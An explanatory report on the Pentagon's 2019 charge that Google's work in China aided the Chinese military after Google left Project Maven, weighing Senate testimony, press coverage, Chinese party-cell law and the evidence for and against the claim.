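# The Pentagon's 2019 criticism of Google's work in China after its exit from Project Maven

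## What were Google's ties to the Pentagon and to China before March 2019?

On 14 March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the top US military officer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military. At the same hearing, Acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan complained of Google's "lack of support for the Department of Defense", as Doubleday reported in *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD* (2019). Nine months earlier Google had announced that it would let its contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon artificial intelligence (AI) programme, expire.

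### What Google did for Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started it after raising concerns about China's progress in military AI. The programme's first task was to search drone video using machine learning, in which software learns from examples. People labelled objects in images by hand (150,000 images by December 2017), engineers trained models on these images, and the models picked out similar objects in new footage for Air Force analysts to examine.

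Google joined Project Maven in September 2017. According to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon*, Maven used TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, to sift through thousands of hours of video. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes an internal timeline in which Google's engineers were also building software for "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of certain kinds of objects, reworking the user interface with the military, and considering harder problems that the customer had raised. In October 2017 a Google team went to Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who were to start testing the product in June 2018. That same month Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (not Patrick Shanahan), who led Maven, visited 50 of the people working on it at Google. By March 2019 he ran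 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon created in 2018 to spread AI through the US military.

Accounts of the contract's value differ. Diane Greene, who headed Google's cloud business, told employees that it was "only" for $9 million. In emails from September 2017, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year. Black was writing to colleagues just after the signing, when there was no protest to calm, so her figure is the better guide to what Google expected to earn. She also saw the deal as a way to win larger business. She wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless", and she tied Maven directly to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial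 cloud services. The contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, on terms that stopped either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

### The protest and the end of the contract

The arrangement stayed secret until March 2018, when The Intercept and Gizmodo reported it. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". A dozen employees then resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition, according to the Arms Control Association. On 1 June Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

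Accounts of when Google left Maven differ, partly because some date the announcement and others date when the work was due to end. Roll Call places the withdrawal in June 2018, when Google announced its decision, but the work continued after that. Greene described an 18-month contract that would end in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018), citing several people who knew of the announcement, reported that Google would continue through that month. The Associated Press (2018) gave the end of 2019, but it was relaying other outlets' stories, and an 18-month contract signed in September 2017 cannot run that long.

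The contract therefore ended in March 2019, but it is less certain whether it ended before or after the hearing on the 14th. At the start of March, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, sent an email about the handover. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, described another company's takeover of the work as still to come. Google was probably still under contract when Dunford spoke, since the 2018 report said it would work "through" March, but neither Greene nor Walker is on record giving an exact day.

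Walker's email also suggested that Google's break with Maven was incomplete. He wrote that the new contractor, which he did not name, would use ordinary Google Cloud computing services for some of Maven's workloads. He distinguished this "basic compute service" from Google's cloud AI products and said an internal ethics review had approved the vendor. He did not say which workloads he meant or how Google would be paid.

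### Was Maven a weapons project?

The protesters thought so, and asked Google to renounce "warfare technology" altogether. Jack Shanahan thought they had misunderstood. He argued later in 2019 that Maven was not meant to produce a weapon, but said "we lost the narrative very quickly". *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) described the job as "low-res object identification" and said that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Yet Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, Maven's chief, had spoken of increasing the ability of weapon systems to detect objects, and Doubleday describes the software as a tool for identifying "objects and potential targets".

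Much of this dispute is about the word "weapon". The software Google worked on identified objects in video and left people to decide what to do about them. But if its detections inform a decision to strike, the software contributes to the strike, and an engineer who objects to helping with strikes has little reason to be reassured that someone else makes the decision. Whether the military used Maven's detections this way matters more, and the public knew very little about that in 2018.

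On 18 November 2026, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published a joint investigation that drew on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the US raid of October 2019 on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home in a vehicle with two friends, lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

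The investigation's other part is statistical. Manson dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, so Shabibi took Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there and compared the two years before that month with the two years after. The full counts appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a blog summary of The Intercept's article:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
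|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

These figures do not measure the effect of AI. Shortly before Maven reached Somalia, President Trump had designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could by itself raise the number of strikes and deaths. Because the information is classified, no one outside the military can tell which strikes used Maven, and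 The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". The military may be unable to tell either. In March 2026 a spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version in The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) adds that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to the programme's advocates, including Palantir, the data company that took over from Google and told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. But the comparison is too confounded to detect a benefit or prove a harm. Manson's figures measure accuracy more directly. The first Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar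 terrain, and at times less than 10 percent, though Shabibi does not tie those numbers to Somalia, whose footage had supplied the first training data.

The Barisha account, which rests largely on one book, is more relevant to the old dispute than the Somalia counts are. If it is right, a Maven detection led to an attack within a single operation, as the protesters had feared. It is much weaker evidence about Google's role. The raid took place seven months after Google's contract ended. Maven reached Somalia while Google was under contract, but half a year before analysts were due to begin testing Google's product. Several contractors helped to train the models.

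### The AI Principles and the JEDI contract

On 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which it has since revised. They set out seven objectives and then four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
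- surveillance that breaks international norms;
- technologies built for ends that conflict with broadly recognised principles of international law and human rights.

The document still allowed Google to work with the military. It listed cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue as areas for that work, and Google promised to look actively for more.

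Gizmodo pointed out at the time that these rules did not make clear whether Google could have worked on Maven. The answer depends on how "principal purpose" and "directly facilitate" are interpreted. Maven can seem permissible under Greene's description of the project but forbidden in light of Barisha. Under the principles, Google also had to consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or custom solutions, which helps to explain why Walker could approve basic computing for Maven's next contractor after Google had given up building the detection software.

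The first large contract to come up under the new rules was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years. On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google announced that it would not compete. It said in a statement, which GeekWire printed in full, that it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles and that parts of the contract lay outside its current government certifications. It also said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had been willing to divide the contract among several companies.

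The second reason was serious because Google trailed Amazon and Microsoft in obtaining security authorisations (Los Angeles Times, 2018), and GeekWire judged that it was unlikely to win anyway. Google's statement is consistent, since a divided contract would have let it choose the parts that suited both its certifications and its principles. But because the company was poorly placed to win, it is hard to treat its decision on JEDI as purely a matter of conscience. Critics in Washington and elsewhere objected to the contrast with Google's work in China. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, reported that some people were asking why the principles ruled out a Pentagon contract while Google went on building a censored search engine for China.

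### Google in China

That search engine was Dragonfly, a prototype whose details Google engineers leaked in 2018. It would have complied with the Chinese Communist Party's censorship rules and, according to Roll Call, allowed Beijing to monitor its citizens. In early 2019 Pichai told US lawmakers that Google had "effectively ended" the project. Google did not declare it terminated until July, so at the time of the March hearing there was still room to doubt that it had ended.

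Google's AI research in China was public and separate from its Pentagon work. Li (2017), in *Opening the Google AI China Center*, announced the Beijing office on 13 December 2017 and said it would focus on basic AI research. Three months earlier, Fei-Fei Li, the Google scientist who was to lead the centre, had warned colleagues on the Maven email chain about headlines on Google "secretly building AI weapons". Shi (2017), in *Google to open AI center in Beijing*, described a small group of researchers supported by hundreds of Chinese engineers. Google had about 600 employees in China at the time, roughly half of them engineers working on global products. The centre was also to publish research, sponsor conferences and work with Chinese academics. In a note later added to Li's announcement, Google said that it disbanded the centre after two years and no longer does AI research in China.

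Google also had ties to Chinese universities. On 28 June 2018, three weeks after Google published its AI Principles, Tsinghua University in Beijing announced a new AI institute and named Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, to its advisory committee on computer science. Synced (2018) reported that Dean wanted to promote exchanges between Google and China. VentureBeat reported that the institute planned to study core algorithms and new kinds of AI hardware and to work closely with Google, and that the company was already involved in research at Peking University.

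American officials worried about this work, though none of it was overtly military, because of military-civil fusion, China's national strategy of putting civilian technology and research to military use. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and the strategy aims to let them use what companies and universities develop. Robert Work, who had founded Maven, applied this point to Google, arguing that the PLA could use whatever a firm develops in China for commercial purposes.

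## What did Dunford and the two Shanahans tell the Senate?

Dunford had been making an argument much like Robert Work's for four months before he repeated it to the Senate. On 17 November 2018, at the Halifax International Security Forum, he told the BBC presenter Yalda Hakim that he had "a hard time" with companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market and then did not want to work with the US military. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Frustrated By Silicon Valley Rejection* (2018) and The Day's *U.S. military chief says tech giants should work with Pentagon* both noted that he avoided naming Google. Task & Purpose quoted the remark at greater length, including his objection to projects that share intellectual property with the Chinese, "which is synonymous with sharing it with the Chinese military".

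Dunford's claim that sharing technology with anyone in China amounts to sharing it with the PLA is the core of what he would say in March. By that reasoning, a critic needs to show only that a company shares technology with someone in China. Breaking Defense reported that Dunford cited the censored search engine Google was developing for China as an example, though he did not name the company. *Great Power Strategy Affects DOD Priorities, Allocations, Dunford Says* (Garamone, 2018), the Pentagon's own write-up of the interview, covered budgets and military competition but left out the technology companies.

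Three weeks later, on 6 December, Dunford did name Google. David Ignatius of the Washington Post asked him what he would say to the Google employees who had protested against working with the Pentagon. Dunford answered, "Hey, we're the good guys," according to *Dunford Discusses Near-Peer Competition, Keeping U.S. Military Edge* (Garamone, 2018). He found it "inexplicable" that "we" would make compromises to get ahead in China, where the government restricts freedom and takes companies' intellectual property. He also doubted that people at Google would enjoy a world order built on Russian or Chinese norms. He named no other technology company, according to Reuters' *Top U.S. general urges Google to work with military* (2018).

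His complaint had shifted slightly from companies sharing their technology, which he talked about at Halifax, to China taking it, which he talked about in December. He does not claim in either published account of the December interview that Google's work was helping the Chinese military.

### Jack Shanahan's hearing on 12 March

Jack Shanahan was the first of the three to testify, appearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities on 12 March 2019. He had run the JAIC for just over two months. Patrick Shanahan had ordered its creation in June 2018, when he was deputy secretary of defense. Jack Shanahan appeared with Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Michael Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military.

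Nobody mentioned Google at this hearing, either in the 76 minutes of testimony and questions printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021) or in the witnesses' prepared statements. Project Maven came up repeatedly, but as a source of lessons about data, testing and contracts. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who led the questioning about Google two days later, belonged to the subcommittee but was not one of the four senators present.

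Jack Shanahan wrote in his prepared statement that Chinese and Russian spending on military AI threatened to erode American advantages. Senator Jeanne Shaheen then asked how worried the witnesses were that China was stealing American intellectual property, including AI. Jack Shanahan replied that all of them were concerned and that the government had taken the problem much more seriously in the past two years. He gave the example of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker whose technology the US government was trying to persuade others not to use. He added that Maven and the JAIC were working to protect their data and to stop outsiders from learning how they had built their algorithms.

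These worries are about Chinese companies and Chinese thieves. He came closest to criticising American companies in a later answer to Shaheen about Chinese venture capital, in which he was asking the Pentagon to become a better customer. He did not want the best American AI companies to depend on money from "places like China", but he said "that's what's going to happen" if the Pentagon gave them no opportunity.

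Brown made a stronger claim about China, telling the senators that "by law" every commercial AI innovation there passes immediately to the Chinese military. If that were literally true, any AI that Google developed commercially in China would reach the PLA, and Dunford's charge would need little more evidence. But Brown did not say which law he meant, and his written statement, which has footnotes for its other claims about Chinese policy, does not repeat the point. The only Chinese law that Patrick Shanahan quoted to the full committee two days later is narrower. It requires private companies to give "technical support and assistance" to public security and national security organs. A government could demand a great deal under such a law, but it would not receive every innovation automatically.

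Brown also doubted that ethics explained the Pentagon's trouble with Silicon Valley. "More often than not", he said, the obstacle was "misaligned economics", because the Pentagon was slow and awkward to sell to. His unit had signed contracts with 103 companies, 43 of them new to defence work, and he described most AI companies as willing partners. His figures cover only companies that chose to apply, so they leave out any that stayed away on principle, but they suggest that Google's withdrawal was not typical of the industry.

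In written questions sent afterwards, Senator Gary Peters asked Jack Shanahan why Google had pulled out of Maven. Shanahan answered that Google had been one of many subcontractors and had no direct contract with Maven or the JAIC. He said it had completed the agreed work and then publicly withdrawn from consideration for a renewal. He declined to speculate about its reasons and wrote that private industry "has the right to engage in contracts as they see fit". He concluded that the Pentagon had to adapt to companies that did not depend on it for business and whose employees might have ethical concerns.

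Jack Shanahan did not mention China in that answer, although Peters had given him an easy opportunity to repeat the charge against Google. The omission is more striking because he may well have written the answer after Dunford's testimony, when the charge was well known. The answers are undated, but one of Brown's, in the same set, describes something his unit did in April 2019.

### Patrick Shanahan names Google

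The full committee met on 14 March to discuss a national defence budget of $750 billion. Google came up because of a passage in the statement Patrick Shanahan had submitted in advance, although the passage named no company. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Patrick Shanahan (2019) wrote that some US companies had "voiced ethical qualms" about developing advanced technology with the Pentagon, and that some had even ended relationships with it, "often while continuing to work with China".

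The passage comes towards the end of a section headed "Technology Theft", after paragraphs on Chinese espionage cases in nearly all FBI field offices, the indictment of Huawei executives, and military-civil fusion. A reader could easily take the unnamed companies to be part of the same problem, although he did not write that their work benefited the Chinese military. He also warned that a US company opens itself to theft if it works with Chinese companies "without proper safeguards", but nobody in the exchange that followed asked what safeguards Google had.

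Hawley read the sentence about ethical qualms aloud and asked, "What are we talking about, here?" Patrick Shanahan replied that he thought they were talking about Google, its support to China and its lack of support to the Pentagon, according to the official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Posture* (2019).

Hawley then said that Google had "refused to work with the Department of Defense". Patrick Shanahan corrected him, saying "they haven't refused" and that Google had said only that it would not continue to do business with the Pentagon "on certain contracts". When Hawley asked whether Google was doing business in China in a way that benefited "our Chinese competitors", Patrick Shanahan replied, "Correct."

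Asked to say more, he gave the only explanation either witness offered of how the benefit came about. He said China fuses commercial business with the military and state-owned enterprises account for $5 trillion of its economy, so technology developed in the civil world passes to the military world through "a direct pipeline." He added that theft of American technology speeds this up.

This argument would apply equally to any foreign technology company with engineers in China. The size of the state-owned sector shows how much of the economy the government controls, but not how research by Google's own employees would get into that sector. Patrick Shanahan's "pipeline" also begins inside China's civilian economy, so Google's technology would have to enter that economy before passing to the PLA, which most people would call an indirect benefit.

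### From "indirect" to "direct"

Hawley then asked whether it was correct that Google, "an American company, supposedly", was "refusing to work with the Department of Defense" while working in China in a way that "at least indirectly benefits the Chinese government". Patrick Shanahan again objected to the word "refuse", saying he had not heard it, "but there's a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". He did not dispute the rest of Hawley's description.

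Hawley invited Dunford, who had been nodding, to speak. Hawley had asked about the Chinese government, but Dunford answered about the Chinese military. He hesitated over the kind of benefit, saying first that Google's work in China "is direct -- is indirectly benefiting the Chinese military". He recalled telling industry that "we're the good guys", as he had in December, and said that Patrick Shanahan had expressed the general view of the Pentagon's leaders. Those leaders, he said, watched "with great concern when industry partners work in China", knowing of "that indirect benefit". He then said that "indirect" might not fully describe it: "It's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military."

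The wording matters because this last sentence became the news. When Dunford named Google, he said its work helped the Chinese military indirectly. When he raised this to "more of a direct benefit", he was speaking about industry partners in general. He surely meant to include Google, since the whole exchange was about Google, and he did not object when others took him that way. Defense One (2019) reported that he defended the charge a week later in a talk at the Atlantic Council. But he made the stronger claim as a second thought and gave no fact to explain the change.

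Neither man gave evidence specific to Google in the exchange. They named no project, product, research paper or Chinese partner, cited no case of technology reaching the PLA, and did not mention the Beijing AI centre or Dragonfly. Dunford spoke only of "the work that Google is doing in China", which could mean the AI research, the search engine or the engineers working on global products. They may have known more than they could say in an open hearing, but neither said so.

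Hawley summed up "for the record" that Google's work "directly or indirectly" benefited the Chinese government and that the company was "happy to help" the Chinese military, "at least indirectly". He was still using the weaker word, "indirectly", after Dunford's correction. By saying "happy to help", he also attributed a motive to Google, which neither witness had done. He then asked how the United States could keep its advantage in AI. Patrick Shanahan said that the new budget doubled the Pentagon's investment in AI and that American talent needed to support the country in great-power competition.

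### What the press release and the headlines changed

Senator Hawley's office was less careful than Hawley had been. In the opening sentence of its press release that day, *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), the office wrote that both Patrick Shanahan and Dunford had confirmed that Google's work "is directly benefitting the Chinese military". Patrick Shanahan had agreed that the work benefited Chinese competitors, not that it directly benefited the military, and he had used the word "direct" about the flow of technology within China.

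The release includes a partial transcript that begins with Hawley's second summary, so it omits Patrick Shanahan's first correction of "refused" and his account of the pipeline, the only reason anyone had given for believing the charge. It keeps his second correction and Dunford's initial "indirectly". Anyone who read to the end could see that the headline used the stronger of Dunford's two descriptions and applied it to Google alone.

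Some news outlets also departed from the testimony. The headline of the Daily Caller's *Google Refuses To Work With US Military* (2019) used the verb "refuse", which Patrick Shanahan had twice rejected, though the article quoted a Google spokesperson telling CNN that the company was working with the military on cybersecurity, logistics, transportation and planning. The headline of IT Pro's *Top US general accuses Google of working to ‘directly benefit’ Chinese military* suggested that Google intended to help the Chinese military. Dunford had described a benefit but had not accused Google of intending it. Defense One wrote that he had been talking about Google's "AI venture in China", which is a reasonable guess but more specific than anything he told Hawley. Doubleday's trade report, published early that afternoon, stayed closer to the testimony with a headline about Google's "lack of support"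 for the Pentagon.

### Jack Shanahan's different worry

Jack Shanahan returned to the subject at a Pentagon briefing in late August 2019, when a Business Insider reporter asked him about competition with China. He agreed with his superiors that military-civil fusion mattered, saying it gave China "a leg up" because the Chinese could "take commercial and make it military as fast as they can". He said the US government ran a real risk of moving more slowly than China in AI unless it strengthened its ties with industry and universities.

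Jack Shanahan brought up Google to make a point about Chinese companies. He had asked someone who spends time in China working on AI whether a company there could walk away from military work after its employees objected, as Google had with Project Maven. "He laughed and said, 'Not for very long,'" Shanahan recalled. A second-hand joke from an unnamed acquaintance is weak evidence about how Chinese companies behave, but it shows Shanahan's concern that the Pentagon had to win the cooperation he believed the PLA could count on.

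Dunford and Jack Shanahan both started from military-civil fusion but made different arguments. Dunford's charge holds only if Google's work in China reaches the PLA in some way. Jack Shanahan was concerned that Chinese companies help their military more readily than American companies help theirs, which would be just as serious if Google had no staff in China.

Dunford and Jack Shanahan also placed responsibility differently. Dunford found Google's choices inexplicable. Shanahan said that the old ties between the military, industry and universities had "splintered", partly because several incidents had shaken public trust in the government, and he told reporters that the Pentagon would have to work hard to repair them. He had no complaint about Google's work on Maven itself, and in November, according to FedScoop, he praised the "tremendous support" the company had given it. He also did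 not consider China's advantages decisive. He said China was ahead in data and speed of adoption, but the data it collected from its own society was very different from military video shot over Afghanistan and Iraq, the kind of footage the Pentagon could use to build AI for the battlefield.

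## Did Google's work in China help the Chinese military?

No public evidence ties a particular Chinese military capability to Google's work in China. Dunford instead based his argument on how the Chinese system operates. On 21 March 2019, in an interview with CNN's Barbara Starr at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he explained that argument more fully than he had in the Senate.

### Dunford's argument about party cells

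Dunford told Starr that a company doing business in China must typically host a cell of the Chinese Communist Party, an organised group of the party members on its staff. He said the cell leads to the company's intellectual property "finding its way to the Chinese military". It did not matter to him that the cell belongs to the party and not to the army, because he saw only "a distinction without a difference" between the party, the government and the military, according to Nextgov's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019).

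He also warned that the Chinese government would use American technology to help party members, who he said made up 6 percent of the population, control the other 94 percent. He said it was already using technology this way against the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This charge is grave, but it is separate from whether Google's work helped the Chinese military, because a government can use AI to watch its citizens without its army gaining anything.

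Google had already said, in a statement first given to the Wall Street Journal, "We are not working with the Chinese military." But Dunford thought Google could help the military without working with it, because the Communist Party would give it whatever Google developed in China.

Dunford was blunter after he retired. In *America's Place in the New World Order* (2020), he recalled a "prevailing notion" that the limits Google set on its work did not help China. This time he cited military-civil fusion and China's treatment of intellectual property, not party cells, and said it was "just not possible" that related work was not contributing to the PLA's capabilities.

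Google's denial and Dunford's charge can therefore both be true, because Google denied having a relationship with the Chinese military, while Dunford alleged that the company's work in China ended up helping it. But "just not possible" is an inference from how China is governed, so its strength depends on each step of the reasoning.

### Did Google have to host a party cell?

Chinese law gives Dunford some support on this point. Article 19 of the Company Law then in force required companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for party organisations, and the party's constitution calls for one in any enterprise with three or more full party members. The Company Law requirement is now Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), adopted by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Laband explained in *Fact Sheet*, written for members of the US-China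 Business Council, a trade group, that the requirement applies to foreign-owned companies but not to foreign representative offices.

Google would probably have passed the threshold for a party cell. If party members were as common among its roughly 600 employees in China as in Dunford's figure for the whole population, it had about 36. It is unknown whether they had formed a cell. The Daily Beast reported in *U.S. Must Put a Ban on Google Helping China* that it had asked Google whether the Beijing AI centre hosted one and had not received a reply.

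Estimates of how many foreign companies had party cells differ widely. Qi Yu, a deputy head of the party's organisation department, said that 70 percent of more than 100,000 foreign-funded enterprises had them at the end of 2016, according to China Daily (2017). But SHINE's *New technologies come handy to Party secretaries* reported only about 400 party branch secretaries in Shanghai's more than 30,000 foreign companies, and said such companies had no obligation to have ties with the party. The two sources may have counted different kinds of company, but that could hardly explain the whole gap. Qi also had a reason to prefer the high number, because his department was responsible for building up the party's organisations.

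The trend, at least, supported Dunford's claim about party cells. According to *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, a CSIS brief by Scott Livingston, the authorities enforced the rule only lightly for nearly two decades, then began a push in 2012. The party reported that 73.1 percent of private companies had a party organisation by 2018, up from 58.4 percent in 2013. Dunford said both that companies "typically" had to host a cell and that the requirement was automatic. "Typically" is easier to defend, but the Atlantic Council's report of the event, *US Joint Chiefs chairman makes the case for keeping US troops* (Wemer, 2019), began the quotation just after that word.

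### Would a cell pass technology to the PLA?

The point about Communist Party cells is the weakest part of the argument. Laband found nothing in Chinese law that gave a cell in a foreign company any part in running it, and suggested that the cell might organise activities outside work or carry messages between staff and managers. Qi told reporters that cells helped foreign companies understand Chinese policies and settle salary disputes, according to The Fiscal Times. But Qi was reassuring investors, and Laband was describing what the law required, which may be less than officials ask for.

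Livingston collected more troubling examples of party involvement in foreign companies' Chinese operations. A Chinese commentator wrote that the party secretary at Mercedes-Benz's joint venture attended its economic management meetings throughout and could take part in major decisions. At a Samsung subsidiary, all seven Chinese executives were party members. Some state-owned companies had asked their American partners to let the party organisation approve critical matters before the board saw them, though Laband reported that companies had successfully resisted.

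A secretary who attends management meetings can learn a lot about a company's plans. But none of these cases involves a cell handing technology to the PLA, and most come from joint ventures, where a Chinese partner already shares control. Google named no such partner when it announced the Beijing centre. Dunford inferred the loss of the technology directly from the existence of a cell, but Livingston himself concluded that a cell does not necessarily mean party control and that outsiders have to judge its influence case by case.

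His argument is stronger if it doesn't rely on party cells within companies. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has said that party members' "first duty is to work for the Party". An official could therefore put pressure on an individual engineer who was a party member, whether or not the employer had a cell. How much the official obtained would depend on the engineer's access to Google's systems.

Dunford was right that the party commands the PLA, but this does not mean that the PLA receives everything party members know. Someone has to notice that a piece of commercial research is useful, get it to a military laboratory and adapt it. A party that controls both commercial research and the military can order this more easily than an elected government could, but Dunford gave no example of it doing so with Google's technology.

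### How Google's work could have reached the PLA

No one has produced a direct contract between Google and the Chinese military, which would settle the matter. Even Google's fiercest critics in Congress did not allege one when they listed their complaints. In a U.S. Senate letter (2019) to Pichai, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio wrote that Google's work in China provided "a direct benefit" to the Chinese military. Their only source for this was a Reuters report on Dunford's testimony, so the letter adds no evidence to what Dunford had said.

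Technology might also have passed to Chinese companies, by agreement or by theft. Cotton and Rubio objected that Google had been developing smart speakers with Huawei until President Trump put it on a trade blacklist. They contrasted this with a Google representative's testimony, three weeks before the letter, denying under oath that the company did substantial business in China. The project is a fair reason to doubt that testimony but poor evidence that Google helped the PLA, since the speakers were for American homes and the senators feared that Huawei would use them to eavesdrop.

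Theft from Google has since become a more concrete worry. In April 2026, a former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and used them to build a company (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). This supports Patrick Shanahan's warning about theft in general. But Google was the victim, and a company can lose its secrets from an office in any country.

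How much Google's training of researchers helped the military is harder to assess, because it depends on where they worked next. The Beijing centre hired Chinese researchers, who could later take what they had learned to a university laboratory with military projects. Google was also drawing on expertise China already had. Li pointed out in the 2017 announcement that Chinese authors had produced 43 percent of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015. A small centre could have added only a little to a research community of that size, though a few very good researchers can matter to a particular project.

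The most specific case involves published research. In July 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that a Google scientist had taken part in research in Beijing on selecting moving targets on a touch screen. China's largest government science institute said the technique had applications in the military, medicine and education, and that it made selection more than 50 percent faster and nearly 80 percent more accurate. Chen's *Google denies link to China's military over touch-screen tools* cites two unnamed Chinese researchers who said the technique could help pilots of China's J-20 stealth fighter.

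The scientist was Shumin Zhai, who studies how people use computers. His two co-authors worked at a state laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their algorithm predicts where a finger will land. Google replied that the paper was "simply not about military applications" and that such research improves navigation by finger or stylus in any app. Zafar's article *Did Google Help China Develop Targeting Tech For 5th Gen Fighters?* included the reply but also said the research "will help" Chinese fighter pilots, while Chen reported only that it could.

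Google's and the institute's descriptions of the paper are compatible, because the same technique can be used in both a phone game and a cockpit. One Chinese AI researcher told the South China Morning Post that foreign scientists could be asked to develop an algorithm without learning how it would be used. Dunford had something similar in mind, and in this case a Chinese state institute itself advertised a military use for work done with Google. But neither Chen's sources nor the institute said that the PLA had adopted the technique.

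Publication also makes any benefit to the Chinese military less dependent on Google's presence in China. The PLA can read a paper written in California as easily as one written in Beijing, and anyone can download TensorFlow, the Google toolkit that Project Maven used. A joint project, however, also puts a Google expert to work on a problem that a Chinese institute wants solved.

### Elsa Kania's assessment

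Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more cautious than either Dunford or Google. She said in IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* that there did not seem to be definitive evidence, at least in open sources, that Google's activities had directly benefited Chinese military technology. But she saw "a real risk" that they could, by transferring technology and developing talent.

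Kania was concerned about universities, noting that Google's "current and potential partners" included Tsinghua and Shanghai's Fudan University, both committed to military-civil fusion. These ties are a stronger reason for concern than party cells, because the universities could pass Google's work to the PLA and have a declared reason to do so. Establishing that this happened would require knowing which laboratories Google worked with and what else those laboratories did. Jeff Dean's seat on a Tsinghua advisory committee, the best-documented of these ties, does not show either.

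She added that the risks were "not unique to the case of Google". Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft all had research centres in China that developed AI applications or trained local engineers. If Dunford's reasoning was sound, it applied to them too, as he acknowledged at the Atlantic Council: "This is not about me and Google." This does not show that Google's work in China was harmless, but it suggests that the work was not what set Google apart. IEEE Spectrum suggested that Google had drawn more anger because it was more wary than some of its rivals about lending its expertise to the US military.

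Kania regarded the openness of American research, including partnerships with Chinese colleagues, as a large competitive advantage for the United States. She wanted American companies to weigh each partner's military connections rather than simply stop such partnerships.

### Thiel's accusations and the Trump administration's review

The investor Peter Thiel made a harsher version of the charge on 14 July 2019, when he opened the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. Gruber (2019) quoted three questions he posed to Google. Thiel asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated its AI work and whether its senior managers believed that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated them. He also asked whether this explained their "seemingly treasonous decision to work with the Chinese military". According to BNN Bloomberg, he wanted the FBI and the CIA to put these questions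 to Google.

The last question assumes what Google denied. Thiel also had interests of his own. He sat on Facebook's board and had co-founded Palantir, which took over from Google on Maven. Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here's What He Doesn't Get* (2019) described Thiel's long-standing rancour against Google and noted that he had donated to Josh Hawley, the senator who had prompted Dunford's charge in March. Thiel could still have been right, but his listeners had little evidence beyond his word.

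After seeing Thiel on television, Trump repeated his claim in a tweet on 16 July and wrote, "The Trump Administration will take a look!" Hong Kong Free Press (2019) called the claim unsubstantiated. That day Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs, told Hawley at a Senate hearing that the company did "very little" in China compared with any other major technology company. The Express Tribune reported that Google again said it did not work with the Chinese military.

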